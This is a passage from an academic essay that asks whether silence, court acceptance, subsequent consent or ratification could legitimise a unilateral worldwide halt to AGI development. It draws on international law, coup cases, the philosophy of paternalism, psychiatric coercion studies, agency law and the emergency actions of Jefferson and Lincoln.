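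Azaria gives two reasons against treating the silence of uninvolved states as acceptance. First, a state entitled to complain about a breach may choose whether to do so, and it would be odd if choosing not to complain counted against it. Second, the duty protects everyone, and if every silent bystander counted as accepting an exception, the most widely shared duties would be the easiest to weaken. She would expect a reaction from the victim, and perhaps from states in the region, members of the Security Council, and other states that join its debate. When her project anonymously surveyed governments' legal advisers, they disagreed about whether uninvolved states are expected to object, and some said they did not know.

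Azaria also wants stronger evidence for changes to the ban on force, because it is a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by agreement among themselves. Changing it requires acceptance by the international community as a whole. She suggests that silence might contribute to this if a broad and representative group of states made the same detailed claim in a debate open to all, such as one in the UN General Assembly. A single government announcing its own exception right after a halt would fall far short of that.

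Scholars have often been less careful. *Quantum of Silence*, a Harvard Law School study by Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019), found that when writers on the use of force appeal to silence, they mostly do so to support wider rights to attack. The study concludes that "there is no quantum of silence that has clear doctrinal force". Their summary, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, allows that some forms of "qualified silence" may have legal effects, but warns against presuming them lightly.

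One of their reasons is that governments often do not know what they are supposed to be accepting. Lewis and colleagues catalogued more than 400 letters, sent between 1945 and 2018, in which states reported acts of claimed self-defence to the Security Council. The UN apparently does not routinely circulate such letters to all its members. A small country may therefore be taken to have accepted a new justification for bombing that its foreign ministry never saw.

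In other cases, states did object, but scholars and journalists overlooked their objections. Elisabeth Schweiger, then a researcher at the University of Groningen, studied the common belief that states had quietly accepted American drone strikes. According to *UN response to drone attacks*, an article in the university newspaper UKrant, she analysed more than 900 meetings of the UN Security Council and Human Rights Council from 2000 to 2016 and found objections that had been missed, some because nobody was paying attention to the Human Rights Council. Governments also tended to speak of "assassination" or "extrajudicial execution", so a researcher searching for "targeted killing" could easily miss their objections. Schweiger adds that real silence has many meanings, so a man whose friends don't reply to a barbecue invitation should not assume they are all coming and buy food for everyone.

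Anyone who claimed that the world had silently accepted a halt would have to do similar work, searching speeches in regional organisations as well as in New York, in many languages, and under whatever names critics had given the event.

### The Syrian reactor and the seizure of Maduro

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria. American officials later identified it as a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it very likely was one. Syria complained that Israel had violated its airspace but denied building a reactor. Hardly any government besides North Korea condemned the attack, although Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor had caused an outcry.

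Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor is a weaker precedent for a secret halt than it looks. One state acted alone to remove a danger and other governments let it pass, but Israel offered no legal argument at the time and did not officially admit to the strike until 2018. On Azaria's test, other governments could not have accepted a claim that nobody had made. Some were probably relieved that Syria would not have a reactor, and others had little wish to defend the Syrian government.

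The reaction was much louder in January 2026, when American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. *Has the U.S. Operation Against Maduro Changed the Prohibition* (Alexianu, 2026) cites a compilation of 119 critical responses, 46 mixed or neutral and 25 supportive.

Those figures appear to come from a list kept by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organisation that condemned the attack. *Tracking Global Responses to US Aggression in Venezuela* (Heinz, 2026) gives almost identical totals for 14 January, with 117 critical responses. Only 37 of these were based on a government's own statements. Heinz counted most of the other governments as critical because they belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement or another group of states that had condemned the operation at the Security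 Council, unless there was evidence that they disagreed. This method is reasonable, since governments join such groups partly to speak through them, but it means that about 80 of the critical entries are inferred from silence. A tally of only the governments that had spoken for themselves would have been much closer.

Even states that supported the operation did not say it was lawful. Greece's prime minister welcomed the end of Maduro's regime and said it was not the time to discuss legality, and Britain's prime minister said his government would "shed no tears". The United States itself called the seizure a law enforcement operation and, in its official statement to the Security Council, did not try to justify it under the UN Charter. Alexianu concludes that the ban on force is unchanged, because no state proposed a new legal exception for others to accept.

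Many governments would probably respond to a successful halt as Greece and Britain did to Maduro's removal. They would be glad that the danger had passed and reluctant to quarrel with whoever had ended it, but they would avoid saying that anyone had been entitled to act. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) argues that such caution has a drawback, since other states must identify and condemn an illegal act to stop it from becoming a precedent.

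### A wrong that takes hold

An old legal maxim holds that no right arises from a wrong (*ex injuria jus non oritur*), so a state does not acquire a province by invading it. But under the principle of effectiveness, the law treats a regime that firmly controls a country as its government for most purposes, however it came to power. Chatham House notes that most states have stopped formally recognising new governments and simply deal with whoever is in control.

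Courts also accommodate accomplished facts. American judges will try a defendant however the police or the army brought him before them, so the illegality of Maduro's capture does little to help him in a New York court. A judge can hear his case without finding that Venezuela agreed to the raid.

The maxim can preserve a claim for a long time if other states insist on it. After the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, the United States refused for half a century to recognise the annexation, although Soviet control was complete. When that control collapsed in 1991, the three countries could resume their independence as the same states that had been annexed. Refusing to recognise a halt would achieve less if nobody could undo it. A government might maintain for decades that its laboratories had been entitled to continue, but in that time it could lose the people who knew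 how to run them.

### Courts after a coup

Judges face the conflict between wrong and fact most directly after a coup, when they have to decide which constitution to apply. In the influential account of the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, each law is valid because a higher one authorizes it, up to the constitution. The constitution's validity rests on a "basic norm", an assumption lawyers make that people ought to obey it. Lawyers make this assumption only about a legal order that people by and large do obey. If a revolution succeeds, they assume a new basic norm, and if it fails, the revolutionaries are guilty of treason under the old one.

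Pakistan's Supreme Court applied this theory in *State v. Dosso* (1958). A council of elders had convicted Dosso of murder under colonial-era frontier rules, and a lower court had ruled that the procedure violated the 1956 constitution's guarantee of equality. Before the Supreme Court decided the appeal, President Iskander Mirza abolished that constitution and declared martial law. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir cited Kelsen and held that a successful coup is a lawful way of changing a constitution, so Dosso had lost the rights he was relying on. The test was whether the change had taken effect, and it did not require popular consent. The court ruled twenty days after the coup. General Ayub Khan forced Mirza out that same night, so it had been premature to treat Mirza's new order as established.

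The court repudiated *Dosso* in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab* (1972), a case about people detained under the martial law that General Yahya Khan had imposed in 1969. Chief Justice Hamoodur Rahman called Yahya a usurper. He objected that Munir had mistaken a theorist's description of how legal systems change for a rule that judges must apply. The court still upheld some of what Yahya's government had done, to spare the public the chaos of treating every official act since 1969 as void. It called this condonation, to make clear that it was not legitimizing his rule. But Yahya had fallen from power the previous December. The same court upheld General Zia-ul-Haq's 1977 coup within months, on grounds of necessity.

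In the Philippines, judges considered what the people thought of a new constitution. President Ferdinand Marcos, who had declared martial law in 1972, wanted the constitution adopted. He postponed the planned plebiscite and instead had "citizens' assemblies" vote in January 1973, often by a show of hands, with people as young as fifteen taking part. He announced that almost 15 million had approved and fewer than 750,000 had objected. In *Javellana v. Executive Secretary* (1973), six of the ten Supreme Court justices found that the vote did not meet the old constitution's requirements for ratification.

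That left the argument that the people had acquiesced in the new constitution anyway. Four of the ten justices thought they had. Two said that nobody could freely accept or reject a constitution under martial law. Others said they could not know because the press was restricted. Six justices nevertheless voted to dismiss the challenge, and the court announced that no judicial obstacle remained to treating the constitution as in force. Marcos could then cite the ruling in his favour.

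A court's decision to uphold a new legal order is good evidence that officials are enforcing its rules. Judges may go along for several reasons, including fear of losing their posts and a sensible wish to keep marriages and contracts valid, and none of these depends on whether the public has agreed to the new order. In *Dosso*, the judges' authority to sit came from a decree that Mirza had issued three days after abolishing the constitution.

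Suppose that, ten years after a halt, an engineer asks a court to let her reopen her laboratory. The judges refuse because the legislature has since adopted the halt's rules and inspectors enforce them throughout the country. The judges have told her what the law now is, and she may have to obey it. Their ruling would be better evidence that the halt is lawful if they could have ruled in her favor and expected the government to comply, but even then it would not amount to her consent.

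## Retrospective consent: approval after the act

An engineer whom nobody consulted about a halt might say ten years later that she has no complaint. Her answer seems more valuable than silence or a court ruling, because she is speaking for herself and knows how things turned out. Some philosophers think such an answer, which they usually call subsequent consent, can serve as permission, so that the earlier act did not wrong her. They developed the idea to defend paternalism (interfering with people for their own good), and most of their colleagues rejected it.

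### A parent's wager

In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak describes a four-year-old called Billy who skips his vegetables and eats only his ice cream. His father starts withholding the ice cream until the vegetables are gone, and Billy protests loudly. Few people think the father does wrong, although Billy does not consent.

Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the poker game) discussed such cases in *Paternalism* (1972). He thought of a parent's interference as a wager that the child will eventually see its wisdom. He called this "future-oriented consent" and meant it as a moral limit on what parents may do. For adults, he asked what protections rational people would accept in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own dangerous and irreversible decisions, which is a form of hypothetical consent.

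Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, complained that he had not developed his suggestion, and built a general theory on actual consent. Her condition covers people who explicitly consent before or after the interference, and people who are afterwards disposed to consent if asked or if told some relevant fact. This second group includes people who never say anything, which brings the theory back towards hypothetical consent.

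The idea that later consent can justify an earlier act drew harsh criticism. Van De Veer argued in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979) that a person keeps a right until she gives it up. If somebody violates her right on Monday and she gives it up on Friday, she still had it on Monday. He found it "surpassingly mysterious" how her later words could change that. Joel Feinberg doubted that anyone could "extract coherence from the strange notion". Tziporah Kasachkoff asked in 1994 whether gratitude makes paternalism acceptable, and pointed out that grateful people can change their minds again.

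### Consenting by not minding

In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that each objection to consent given after an act applies equally to consent given beforehand. Since everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, nobody should reject subsequent consent on those grounds.

Chwang first separates consent from gratitude. In an example he takes from Van De Veer, hoodlums knock a man out and tie him up, so he misses his plane. The plane explodes and kills everyone on board. The man may be very glad that the hoodlums attacked him, but he can still think they acted wrongly and demand compensation. Chwang concludes that the man has not consented.

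Chwang thinks consent depends on the attitude of not minding an act. A person who does not mind an act has considered it and decided not to press charges or seek compensation, even if she would have preferred that it never happened. Chwang once gave this kind of consent to a graduate student who had cited a draft of his paper and asked permission only later. Having this attitude after an act does not seem mysterious, and Chwang thinks this same attitude gives prior consent its force.

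But giving up a claim afterwards differs from granting permission. A lender who writes off a debt gives up her right to the money, and she can do so only because the borrower owed it. Similarly, if the man in the airport had something to waive when he woke up, the hoodlums had already wronged him. Chwang tentatively suggests that subsequent consent might be the same as forgiveness. That would make the difficulty worse, because people normally forgive what they think was wrong. Husak makes a related point with the example of a man whose wife leaves him for somebody else. He later marries a woman he loves more and realises that his first wife did him a favour, but a court dividing the property from his first marriage should not find that he consented to her departure.

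### The consent that never arrives

Van De Veer also objected that if later consent makes an act right, its rightness could depend on whether lightning strikes the person before she can consent. Husak imagines that a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to have an opinion about vegetables, and thinks it absurd that Billy's death would mean his father had acted wrongly.

Chwang replies that an act can be judged either by whether consent is actually given or by whether the actor could reasonably expect it. He doesn't choose between these standards, but insists on using the same one for prior and subsequent consent. If the standard is actual consent, bad luck can also make an actor fail a requirement of prior consent. For example, someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed to an operation she had refused. The surgeon would then operate without consent through no fault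 of his own. If the standard is reasonable expectation, the surgeon meets it, and so does someone who had good reason to expect consent from a person who then died before giving it.

This answers the point about luck but overlooks a difference in what the actor could find out. The deceived surgeon's patient has already refused, and the surgeon could have discovered this by speaking to the patient. An actor who relies on future consent cannot do the same, because nobody has yet given or refused it. If actual consent is the standard, even a perfectly careful person cannot know at the time of deciding whether the act is permissible, so Billy's father cannot use the theory to decide what to do at dinner.

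The standard of reasonable expectation helps Chwang, but it undermines one of his reasons for favouring subsequent consent. He concedes that, on this standard, "strictly speaking, consent conveys no power at all", because the justified expectation supplies the authority. He had recommended subsequent consent partly because it was actual consent, and so more reputable than claims about what someone would have agreed to. Like such claims, an expectation of consent that may never come is only a judgement about somebody's will.

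Chwang compares the actor's power with the power to get a bank loan today, which he says depends on repaying the loan later. But the bank chose to take the risk that the borrower would not repay. When an actor bets on other people's later consent, those people bear the risk without having agreed to anything.

He offers Mill's unsafe bridge as a case where anyone could confidently predict consent. That is true, but the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* gives another explanation for why the officer may seize the man, which is that the man doesn't know about the danger. The man's ignorance exists at the moment of the seizure, whatever he says the next day.

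### Changed minds and altered minds

Kasachkoff asked how a defender of subsequent consent would treat someone who became grateful for an interference and later regretted it. Chwang replies that people also vacillate before an act. A patient may change her mind several times before surgery, and her latest answer is not always the best one, since she might have refused yesterday while sober and agreed just now while drunk. Feinberg gave most weight to the decision a person made most voluntarily. Chwang finds hard cases for that rule too, and leaves the puzzle unsolved for both prior and subsequent consent.

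Still, people can only waver beforehand until the act happens, but they can keep changing their minds about it for the rest of their lives. A man might not mind a halt when he is forty, then resent it at sixty when he develops a disease that AGI might have cured. If his actual consent determines whether the act is permissible, and his latest view counts, an act that was permissible for twenty years has become wrong. Chwang mentions that one could count only people's views at the first possible moment after the act. That would settle the answer, but it would mean asking people when they are probably still shocked and know least about the consequences.

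An actor could also manufacture the consent. If a mad scientist brainwashes bystanders into accepting what he did to them, Chwang says their opinions from before the brainwashing count for more. Children raised in a cult had no earlier opinion, so he looks at how their consent came about and says it has no force if its cause bypassed their capacity to reason. The same test would invalidate prior consent that came from brainwashing, so his parallel between prior and retrospective consent holds here. But he admits he has not worked out which causes are acceptable, and that question would be urgent if an actor controlled schools and news after a halt.

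### People who refused at the time

The hardest case for Chwang is a man he calls Don Juan. Don Juan has sex with women despite their refusal, because he has good reason to expect that they will change their attitude afterwards. This is rape, and a theory that permits it faces a serious objection.

One of Chwang's two replies is that readers probably imagine the women as grateful, and gratitude isn't consent. If a woman did not welcome what happened but afterwards did not mind it, he writes, "arguably Don Juan was permitted after all." Few people will accept this, because it would mean that her refusal protected her only if Don Juan wrongly predicted how she would later feel.

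Chwang's other reply is better. He suggests that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal at the time outweighs consent given at another time. If a woman agrees on Monday to have sex on Tuesday and then refuses on Tuesday, a man who goes ahead rapes her, but nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless in general. Chwang contrasts this with a man who signs a contract to sell his Beatles albums for $50 and changes his mind the next day. Even if he should be able to back out, his change of mind deserves less protection than her refusal.

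*Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (Sun 2025) shows that refusals matter in the same way outside sex. In one example, a man needs surgery to repair a broken nose and tells the surgeon not to do any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway, and the man loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon has seriously wronged him. She then changes the story so that the man is upset when he wakes up, though not enough to press charges, and stops minding after a few years. On Chwang's view, the surgeon turns out to have done nothing wrong, which Sun finds implausible.

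Sun also discusses a real case in which a woman named Jessica, before a canyon swing, told her boyfriend Clayton to push her off the cliff if she couldn't jump. At the edge she repeatedly told him not to. He pushed her anyway, and once she was back on the ground she was glad. Sun thinks Clayton wronged her despite her earlier instructions and later approval, because she had withdrawn her consent before he pushed her.

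Sun limits her argument to serious interferences with people's bodies and allows that different rules may apply to property. A halt would mostly affect property, work and people's say in public decisions, though sabotage could also kill technicians. Chwang could therefore accept Sun's examples and still defend relying on a data centre owner's subsequent consent. But an owner who had refused to shut down would have the same complaint as the patient, that the actor knew of the refusal and ignored it.

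### The stolen ride

Criminal law is close to Sun's view. An English statute of 1285 made it a crime to ravish a woman who assented "neither before nor after", which seems to give later assent some effect. Witmer-Rich (2011), in *It's Good to be Autonomous*, finds that British and American criminal law now gives later assent essentially no effect.

His best exception is a Georgia case from 1908. A man rode somebody else's mule without permission, and the owner offered him a choice between a whipping and paying for the animal. He paid, but prosecutors charged him anyway. The court reversed his conviction because the owner had given "ex post facto consent", but said that such consent worked only for private wrongs about property, not for crimes against society. Witmer-Rich regards the offence as a civil wrong misplaced in the penal code. An owner can settle his own claim for the use of a mule,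 much as Chwang describes, even if the rider had no permission when he set off.

Witmer-Rich also traces disagreement about subsequent consent to two views of why consent matters. One is that each person is the best judge of her own interests. On this view subsequent consent should count for a lot, since people usually judge a film better after seeing it. The other is that consent gives a person control over what happens to her, and subsequent consent comes too late to do that. Enoch reached a similar conclusion about hypothetical consent. A woman who approves of a halt after living under it may be an excellent judge of whether it served her interests, but she had no control over whether it happened.

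A right that later approval can cancel also protects less when someone is deciding whether to act. Suppose the neighbour who wants to fell the diseased oak knows that he will have done nothing wrong if the owner later accepts it. He then only has to predict the owner's reaction, and the more confident he is, the less reason he has to ask. Even if the owner says no, the neighbour can treat the refusal as just more evidence of how the owner will feel next year. Under an ordinary property right, he could not fell the tree without permission, however good his prediction.

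### Patients whom doctors asked later

Doctors sometimes have to enrol patients in research before they can ask for consent. In a trial for cardiac arrest, treatment may have to start within minutes, while the patient is unconscious and her family is on the way. In deferred consent, researchers begin the treatment and ask for consent once the patient or a representative can answer. Chwang hoped that subsequent consent would justify such trials.

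The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 allows researchers to enrol a patient in an emergency trial without prior consent if the emergency is sudden and serious and there is no time to obtain consent from her or her legal representative. Researchers must have scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit to her, the trial must add only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment, and the investigator must know of no earlier objection from her. Researchers must then seek consent without undue delay. If she refuses, she can leave the trial and object to the use of data already collected. An American rule dating from 1996 also requires researchers to consult the communities where they will run such a trial and publicise their plans before it starts.

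These safeguards apply mostly before the patient says anything. Giving her the first dose does not break the rules even if she dies or wakes up and refuses, though a refusal ends her participation. Her later consent gives permission for what comes next, so deferred consent is a much weaker precedent for Chwang's theory than its name suggests.

Psychiatry has more evidence about how people feel after doctors overrule them. Many psychiatrists expect patients to be grateful eventually, a belief that *Coercion in psychiatric care* (2010) calls the "Thank you" test. It cites a review led by Christina Katsakou, in which between 33% and 81% of patients later thought their involuntary admission justified or their treatment beneficial.

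*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (2016), the largest of the more recent studies, covered ten European countries. Researchers interviewed 1,353 involuntary patients at three months, and 62.6% approved of their admission. Approval was lower among patients whom staff had medicated by force (57.7%) than among the others (64.6%). But the researchers reached only two thirds of the patients in the study, so approval across the whole group could be anywhere from about 42%, if none of the missing patients approved, to 75%, if all of them did. About one in nine of those interviewed were still in hospital, where patients may find it harder to criticise the people in charge.

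Results in other studies vary for similar reasons. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* (2022) summarises an English study in which 40% of the involuntary patients interviewed after a year felt their admission had been justified. *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services* (2018), a Japanese web survey, found that 67.9% (only 19 people) of those admitted by order of a prefectural governor thought their admission had been necessary. In the 2022 study's own survey of Norwegian patients shortly after admission, nearly a third of the involuntary patients said they wanted to be in hospital. Some patients who approve later may therefore never have been strongly opposed, so a follow-up survey alone cannot show how many changed their minds.

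Patients who approve of their admission can also have a serious complaint about it. Katsakou and colleagues describe patients with mixed feelings who believed that they had needed treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought that less coercive care might have worked. In another study cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care*, 51% of committed patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person. Like the man who missed his plane, a patient can be glad of the outcome and still want redress. By consent, Chwang means giving up a claim. The approval figures measure endorsement, so they don't show how many patients would give up a claim against the hospital.

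### Asking eight billion people afterwards

A psychiatrist deciding whether to commit a patient can draw on the answers of thousands of former patients, yet she still predicts poorly whether this one will later approve. An actor planning a decisive halt would have no earlier halts to learn from. It would also need to predict the answers of people in very different circumstances, from a contented teacher to a man with a degenerative illness.

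Suppose, for illustration, that humanity divided as the patients in the ten countries did, with about five billion people approving of the halt and three billion disapproving. Even if all five billion also gave up any claim against the actor, they could not waive the others' claims, just as the mule's owner could not settle a claim over a neighbour's horse. The actor would need another justification for what it did to the three billion, such as the danger it prevented. If that justification is good enough for people who object, it presumably also covers those who approve, so the actor did not need their consent.

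Many people would never answer. At the current death rate, some 620 million would die in the first ten years. The sick man, who is among those with most to complain about, might be one of them. Others would live for decades without forming an opinion. Chwang notes that having no attitude to an act is different from not minding it, so he could not count them as consenting. People born later raise a further difficulty. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, considers the debate about whether future generations' consent could justify inherited genetic changes to be "mired in philosophical confusion".

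Chwang's test also assumes that people have a claim they could pursue. The owner of the mule could have gone to court. But if an actor is powerful enough to stop AGI worldwide, an engineer may have no court that can hear her case, and the fact that she didn't sue would be little evidence of whether she minds. To find out, someone would have to offer her compensation or a hearing and see whether she turned it down.

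An actor could follow emergency medicine by asking people soon after the halt began whether it should continue, through somebody the actor does not control, and promising to end it if they refuse. Their answers might then authorize a government to maintain the halt, but would not supply the permission that was missing when it began. Even then, people would have less choice than a trial patient, who can leave the trial by herself, whereas an engineer who voted against the halt and lost would still have to live under it.

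## Agents and officials who act first and ask for ratification

Suppose an assistant at an art gallery agrees to buy a painting for the owner, who has never authorized her to buy anything. He can refuse to pay, or he can ratify the purchase, which means adopting it as his own. The law then treats the sale as though he had authorized it beforehand. Courts apply this rule routinely, though some philosophers find it mysterious that later consent could have such an effect. Officials who broke the law in an emergency have asked legislatures and voters for similar approval after the fact.

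### When a principal can ratify

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Deborah DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains what happens when an agent exceeds her authority. DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, writes that ratification must express the principal's own uncoerced will. It also has to meet five conditions:

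1. The person who acted was the principal's agent, or claimed to be.
2. The principal already existed at the time of the act, and is legally competent when he ratifies it.
3. He knows the material facts.
4. He ratifies before the other party withdraws, or before delay makes it unfair to hold that party to the deal.
5. He accepts the whole transaction, including liability for any lies the agent told to secure it.

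The gallery owner therefore cannot take the painting and refuse the price, or wait five years to see if the painter becomes famous.

The first condition rules out many acts that people are merely glad about. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a lawsuit against five companies over an unlawful advertising text that another firm had sent. The court held that the five companies could not have ratified the text, because the sender was not their agent. An actor that halted AGI in humanity's name might meet this condition, but a company that disabled its rivals for its own advantage would not, even if everyone was glad it had done so.

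The second condition affects children. American law lets a person ratify on reaching adulthood what an agent did for her when she was a child, whereas English and Scots law also require her to have been competent when the agent acted. By the American rule, a girl who was six on the night of a halt could ratify it at eighteen. Her brother, born a year after the halt, never could. (Revolutions raise a related problem, since a revolution may create the people whose approval it needs.)

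Almost everyone would struggle to know enough to ratify the action. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events. For them to meet that standard, the actor would have to publish its reasons for expecting a catastrophe and any evidence that it had been wrong.

DeMott also describes a principal who ratifies because he has little choice. An agent lends the principal's money without permission, and the borrower goes bankrupt. The principal ratifies the loan by filing a claim for the money in the bankruptcy, but he can still sue the agent. A government might likewise keep enforcing a halt because ending it suddenly would start a dangerous race, and still want to prosecute whoever began the halt.

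Legal systems treat a principal's silence differently. In Germany, the other party can ask the principal whether he ratifies a contract, and if he does not answer within two weeks, his silence counts as refusal. Belgian law sets no deadline and can treat a long silence as ratification. An actor that wanted a meaningful answer about a halt would do better to adopt the German rule, because most people would never reply.

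Even a perfect ratification would not end the victims' claims. In the United States, people often invoke ratification to hold an employer liable for an employee's wrongdoing. By analogy, if humanity could ratify the destruction of a data centre, it would take on a duty to compensate the owner.

### Jefferson and the ward's money

In 1803 American envoys agreed to buy Louisiana from France. President Thomas Jefferson thought the Constitution gave the federal government no power to acquire foreign territory, but he also thought the chance might never come again. On 12 August he wrote to John Breckinridge, a senator from Kentucky, that Congress should ratify the treaty and pay for it, and then ask the nation for a constitutional amendment approving what it had done.

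Jefferson compared the government to a guardian who invests his ward's money in neighbouring land. When the ward comes of age, the guardian tells him that he bought it for the ward's good and claims no right to bind him. "You may disavow me", he says, and if the ward does, the guardian must get out of the trouble as best he can.

Jefferson made two claims about consent to the Louisiana Purchase in August 1803. The first was hypothetical, that the government was doing for the people "what we know they would have done for themselves" if they had been able to act. Whether that was true did not depend on what anybody decided later. The second was retrospective and depended on a constitutional amendment that did not yet exist, though he predicted that "we shall not be disavowed by the nation". The nation might have wanted the land in August and regretted the price by the time it voted, or have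 opposed the purchase at first and come to like it. Jefferson used the hypothetical claim to explain why the government should take the risk, but he did not treat it as a substitute for the nation's decision.

Comparing the government to a guardian is a little too generous to the government. A guardian has legal authority over a child's money, and the child cannot yet decide for himself. American voters were adults who could not decide quickly enough. Jefferson also planned to ask them after Congress had paid, when refusing would have meant returning the territory and trying to get the money back from Napoleon.

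They never had the chance, because Congress approved the purchase and paid for it but no amendment followed. The legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) also points out in *Chaos and Rules* that Jefferson admitted in a private letter, but not in public, that he had exceeded the Constitution. Voters re-elected him by a huge margin in 1804, which may show that they liked the purchase. But a vote for a president covers everything he has done, and DeMott requires a principal to specify what he is ratifying.

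The ward in Jefferson's story is the American nation, so the story leaves out the people who already lived in Louisiana and the Native Americans east of the Mississippi, whom he proposed to move to Louisiana in exchange for their land. Even a unanimous vote for the amendment would not have counted as the consent of either group.

### Lincoln and the absent Congress

When the Civil War began in April 1861, Congress was not due to meet until December, according to the Library of Congress's *Lincoln's Message to Congress*. President Abraham Lincoln called it to meet on 4 July and ran the war without it until then.

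In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln said he believed that his first call for 75,000 militia and his blockade of Southern ports were "strictly legal". He was less sure about calling for three-year volunteers and greatly enlarging the regular army and navy, which he had done "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify it. He had also authorized the army to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. He maintained that the Constitution allowed this, and left Congress to decide whether to legislate.

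Lincoln added that he had done nothing beyond Congress's own powers. This mattered because Congress could hardly grant afterwards an authority it had never had. A national legislature has no authority over data centres abroad, so it could not ratify a worldwide halt the way Congress ratified Lincoln's measures.

On 6 August 1861 Congress approved Lincoln's orders about the army, navy and militia, and declared them as valid as if it had authorized them in advance. It put this approval in a bill that also raised soldiers' pay, so members could not vote against the approval without voting against the raise. The statute did not mention his suspension of habeas corpus.

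In the *Prize Cases* (1863), owners of ships that the navy had captured argued that Lincoln lacked the power to impose the blockade alone. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. The majority held that he had the power, but added that if he had needed Congress's authority, the August statute had cured the defect. It cited the maxim that ratification applies retroactively and is equal to a prior command. The dissenters thought the early captures were void and that no later approval could validate them. They had a point, because Congress could waive its own complaint against the president but the ships belonged to other people. Ratification that is unfair to third parties is a similar concern in agency law.

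Congress was not entirely free to refuse. According to an editor's introduction to Lincoln's *Message to Congress in Special Session*, his Republican Party controlled Congress, and most members from the seceding states were absent. Lincoln was also asking for at least 400,000 men and $400 million to continue the war. If Congress had disowned the volunteers, it would have had to send soldiers home while a hostile army was in Virginia. But it could reject part of what he had done without losing the war, and its silence about habeas corpus suggests that it knew this.

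Lincoln described a worse ratification, that of Virginia's secession, in the same message. The state's convention had voted to secede and submitted the decision to a popular vote to be held more than a month later. Before that vote, the state's leaders seized a federal armory and a navy yard and let in Confederate troops. Lincoln denied that a vote held in military camps, "where the bayonets are all on one side", showed what people wanted.

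### Breaking the law openly

Gross drew on such cases after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to propose his extra-legal measures model. He observes that governments rarely let the law stop them in a serious emergency, and that when courts and legislatures stretch the law to accommodate them, the changes tend to outlast the emergency. He would prefer that an official who thinks she must break the law do so openly and for the public good, and then let the public judge her.

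Gross's example is a police officer who is certain that only torture will make a suspect reveal where she has hidden a bomb. Gross would keep the legal ban on torture absolute. If the officer tortures the suspect anyway, he must admit it. The public can then have him prosecuted, or it can ratify what he did through a pardon, an act of indemnity (a law that protects officials from the consequences of illegal acts), or re-election if he holds elected office and the issue was prominent in the campaign. If the public decides nothing, he may still be liable. The suspect may be entitled to compensation even if the public ratifies the torture.

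Gross separates two questions that John Locke had treated as one: what an official should do to avert the disaster, and whether any available option is free of serious wrongdoing. He takes the second question from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Locke allowed a ruler to break the law for the public good and assumed that the people had tacitly accepted this in advance, whereas Gross wants the people to explicitly approve the particular act afterwards.

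Captain George Little's case shows how this can work. During hostilities with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's orders also covered ships coming from them, and Little captured a Danish vessel that had left a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court made him pay the owner damages, although he had followed the president's orders. Congress reimbursed him three years later, which spared him the cost of an honest mistake without making the capture legal. General Andrew Jackson waited 29 years for Congress to repay the $1,000 a judge fined him in 1815 for defying a court in New Orleans.

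Acts of indemnity can give victims much less protection. In 1863 Congress passed a broad one to shield officials from liability for wartime acts, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1884. The British constitutional lawyer A.V. Dicey, whom Owens and Pelizzo quote, thought that ministers must sometimes break the law and "trust for protection to an Act of Indemnity". The need for such an act does little to restrain officials if they can count on getting one.

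Gross therefore relies on uncertainty about ratification to deter officials. Suppose an officer thinks there is an 80% chance that the public will ratify her act, and expects ten years in prison if it doesn't. Her expected punishment is two years, which might deter her from breaking the law for convenience but not from breaking it to save a city. Someone who believes that AGI is about to kill everyone, herself included, would accept even certain imprisonment. The threat of punishment therefore has the least effect on those most convinced of the danger, whether or not they are right.

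David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher, objects in *The compulsion of legality* (2009) that people who give up on governing emergencies by law have two bad options. They can put a veneer of legality over what powerful people want to do, or accept that law does not ultimately constrain the sovereign. Gross avoids the veneer but seems to accept the lack of constraint, because a president who may break any law if the public later forgives him has no legal limit on what he may try.

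Gross replied to such critics in *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (2009). It opens with a quotation asking whether the burden on officials would be so heavy that they would act only in extraordinary circumstances, followed by the reply, "The answer is of course yes, that's the point." Gross had already conceded in *Chaos and Rules* that the public might ratify something terrible, and he thought no constitution could save a people who no longer cared about liberty.

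Court rulings give both Dyzenhaus and Gross some support. In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus describes how South Africa's highest court refused in the 1960s to let the detained activist Albie Sachs have reading and writing materials, because the law allowed the police to put psychological pressure on detainees. Dyzenhaus thinks the ruling encouraged the security forces to believe they could torture people with impunity. He concludes that judges should have used the law's own principles to resist. Gross could answer that the judges did more harm by calling the treatment legal than they would have by leaving the police to answer to the public for it. But most people in apartheid South Africa could not vote, so the public that judged the police would have excluded most of their victims.

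### Refusing to ratify a halt

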